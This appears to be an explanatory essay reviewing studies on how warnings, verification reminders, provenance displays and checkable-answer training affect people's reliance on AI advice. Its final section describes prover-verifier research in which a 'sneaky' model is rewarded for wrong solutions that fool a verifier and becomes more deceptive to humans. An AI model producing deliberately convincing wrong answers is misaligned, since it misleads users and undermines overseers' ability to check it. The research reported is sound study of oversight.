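The simplest remedy is a notice that the AI can be wrong. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested one on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, each with two possible answers, and then read an explanation attributed to ChatGPT of why the other answer was correct. About half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

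The title overstates the result. Most students ignored the advice even without a warning, so there was little reliance to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval includes both the warning cutting the odds that a student changed her diagnosis by more than half and the warning more than doubling them. And because the cases were ambiguous, changing a diagnosis was not necessarily a mistake. The trial is better evidence that these students distrusted ChatGPT than that warnings never work.

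Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. An intervention tested by Spearing and colleagues made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular pieces of misinformation. More specific information looks more promising. Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI tended to fail, which helped them spot errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. Likewise, a driver might learn more from a warning that chatbots often overlook wiring faults, if that were true, than from a warning that chatbots can be wrong.

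Longer training may not protect people completely either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour program on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. Both groups had received the training, so the trial cannot show whether the errors would have lowered scores more without it.

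### Lower reliance or better judgment?

All these remedies may only make people follow the AI less, so that they reject good advice along with bad. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) ran a trial with 400 people that can distinguish a general drop in reliance from a drop in reliance on bad advice.

Each participant answered two difficult LSAT questions, read advice from GPT-4o and could then change their answers. The researchers arranged for the advice to be right about half the time. One group received the advice unmodified. A second also saw a reminder to verify it, a third saw the model's lowest-confidence words highlighted, and a fourth got the reasoning without an explicit answer. The first two columns below cover cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

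The other two columns show how often people would make the right choice between following the AI and keeping their own answer. They apply the earlier formula for scores on two-option questions to these results, but a is now the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. Keeping an answer when the AI is wrong counts as the right choice, even if the person's own answer is also wrong.

| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Good choices if a = 50% | Good choices if a = 90% |
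|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 55.0% | 63.8% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 63.5% | 69.5% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Answer not stated | 58% | 37% | 60.5% | 58.5% |

The reminder reduced the use of wrong advice by 12 percentage points without reducing the use of right advice, so it improved people's judgment. Highlighting reduced the use of wrong advice by 18 points but also reduced the use of right advice by 14, so it mostly made people follow the AI less. A researcher who measured only overreliance would conclude that all three remedies worked and that the reminder was the weakest.

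The objection becomes more serious as AI improves, as the last two columns show. When the AI is right in half of the disagreements, all three remedies beat ordinary advice. When it is right in 90% of them, highlighting and leaving out the answer do more harm than good. This assumes people would respond in the same way to a more accurate AI, but they might not.

The reminder worked less well on the second task, in which people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Bo and colleagues counted people as following the advice if they moved more than halfway from their first estimate to the AI's. By that measure, use of helpful advice fell from 80% to 74% with the reminder, and use of unhelpful advice fell from 61% to 53%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that people relied less on the advice overall without getting better at judging when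 it was helpful.

The encouraging LSAT result needs replication because it rests on two questions and was only just significant (p = 0.04). None of the remedies significantly changed people's final accuracy. All participants had first answered the questions alone, which is a form of cognitive forcing. The reminder might help more when people ask a chatbot immediately, but people might also stop noticing it after a week.

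The remedies also differed in how much time they took, and extra time did not reliably improve judgment. The reminder added very little time, highlighting added more, and working out an unstated answer added the most. In the jar task, people who had to work out the answer spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people given ordinary advice.

### Showing what supports a claim

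A provenance display shows readers which claims have support and where that support comes from, whereas a warning leaves them to find the mistakes themselves. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such a display on 81 people. Each person read three short texts, about silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some texts were fluent inventions, such as a history of silk under a nonexistent "Hua Dynasty".

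Each person saw one text with no signal, one with a "Made with AI" banner, and one with a panel showing how many claims had been verified and by which sources.

| What accompanied the text | Average rating, false text | Average rating, true text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Provenance display | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

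People rated the false texts about as highly as the true ones when they had no signal, but rated the true texts much higher when they had the display.

These averages come from small groups, with 27 people in each if the three groups were equal. Each difference compares one group with the other two. The reported effect sizes then give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.6 to +0.6 points for the difference without a signal. This rules out a large advantage for true texts but does not show that people rated the two kinds equally. For the display, the interval is about 3.1 to 5.2 points, so that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

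The design is a bigger limitation than the sample size. Only one group saw a false text with the display, and that text was about matcha. Among the texts shown without a signal, the only true one was about quantum computing, and the false ones were about silk and matcha. People may find texts about quantum computing harder to believe. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they need to repeat the study with every combination of topic and display.

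The panel was also always right, because the researchers set it by hand. It showed strong support for every true text and none for any false one, so people could do well by believing the panel without judging the text. The trial shows that people will use a reliable signal, but it didn't test whether they can tell when the signal is wrong.

A real display would need software to score the text. Zhang and colleagues built a system that splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each one and gives more weight to trusted sites that match the claim closely. It also generates five answers to the same question and measures how often pairs of them contradict each other. With E for the total evidence and P for the share of contradictory pairs, the score is

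D = (1 − P) × tanh(E/5).

The tanh function keeps the score below 1 however much evidence there is. A claim with one closely matching source from a trusted site adds 1 to E. If the five answers agree, a text with five such claims scores 0.76, while a text with 20 claims, only ten of them supported this way, scores 0.96. The formula adds up the evidence without dividing by the number of claims, so a long answer that is half unsupported can score higher than a short one that is fully supported.

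The score was tested on 200 AI answers, 41 of which another model had labeled false. A randomly chosen true answer would outscore a randomly chosen false one only 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Web evidence alone did no better than chance, partly because many sources also support popular misconceptions. Contradictions between the five answers did somewhat better (60%), but they cannot reveal a mistake the model makes every time. Scoring an answer took between 17 and 26 seconds on average.

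With scoring this weak, the display could make overreliance worse, because it would sometimes show apparent support for a false text. Links to sources that the reader can open are safer in this respect. Blanchard and colleagues found that source citations tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, and they think this is because sources reduce the effort needed to check an answer.

### Training models to give checkable answers

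Developers can also try to make answers easier to check. In 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this for grade-school math problems with a method called prover-verifier games. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, learned to write solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In the "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier judged correct. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

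As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the prover had trained only against a small model. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became harder to check. But training for checkable solutions improved the prover's accuracy less than training for correctness alone.

Training a model to write clearer solutions avoids the main weakness of warnings, since clarity can make right answers easier to accept and wrong ones easier to reject. But the same training also made the model's "sneaky" solutions, which are wrong but meant to look right, more deceptive, and people became worse at judging them. Although a developer would not release these solutions, they show how convincing a wrong answer can become.

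Later research gives more reason for caution about weak checkers. In Cai and colleagues' study, explanations made AI graders more lenient, though those graders had no training against a sneaky prover. Debate also became a less successful way to supervise an AI as the AI got stronger.

The method also requires enough training solutions labeled as correct or incorrect for the verifier to learn to recognize bad ones. Labeling is easy for grade-school math. To train a chatbot the same way to diagnose cars, a developer would need thousands of cases in which a mechanic had found the actual fault, including some in which the battery was fine.
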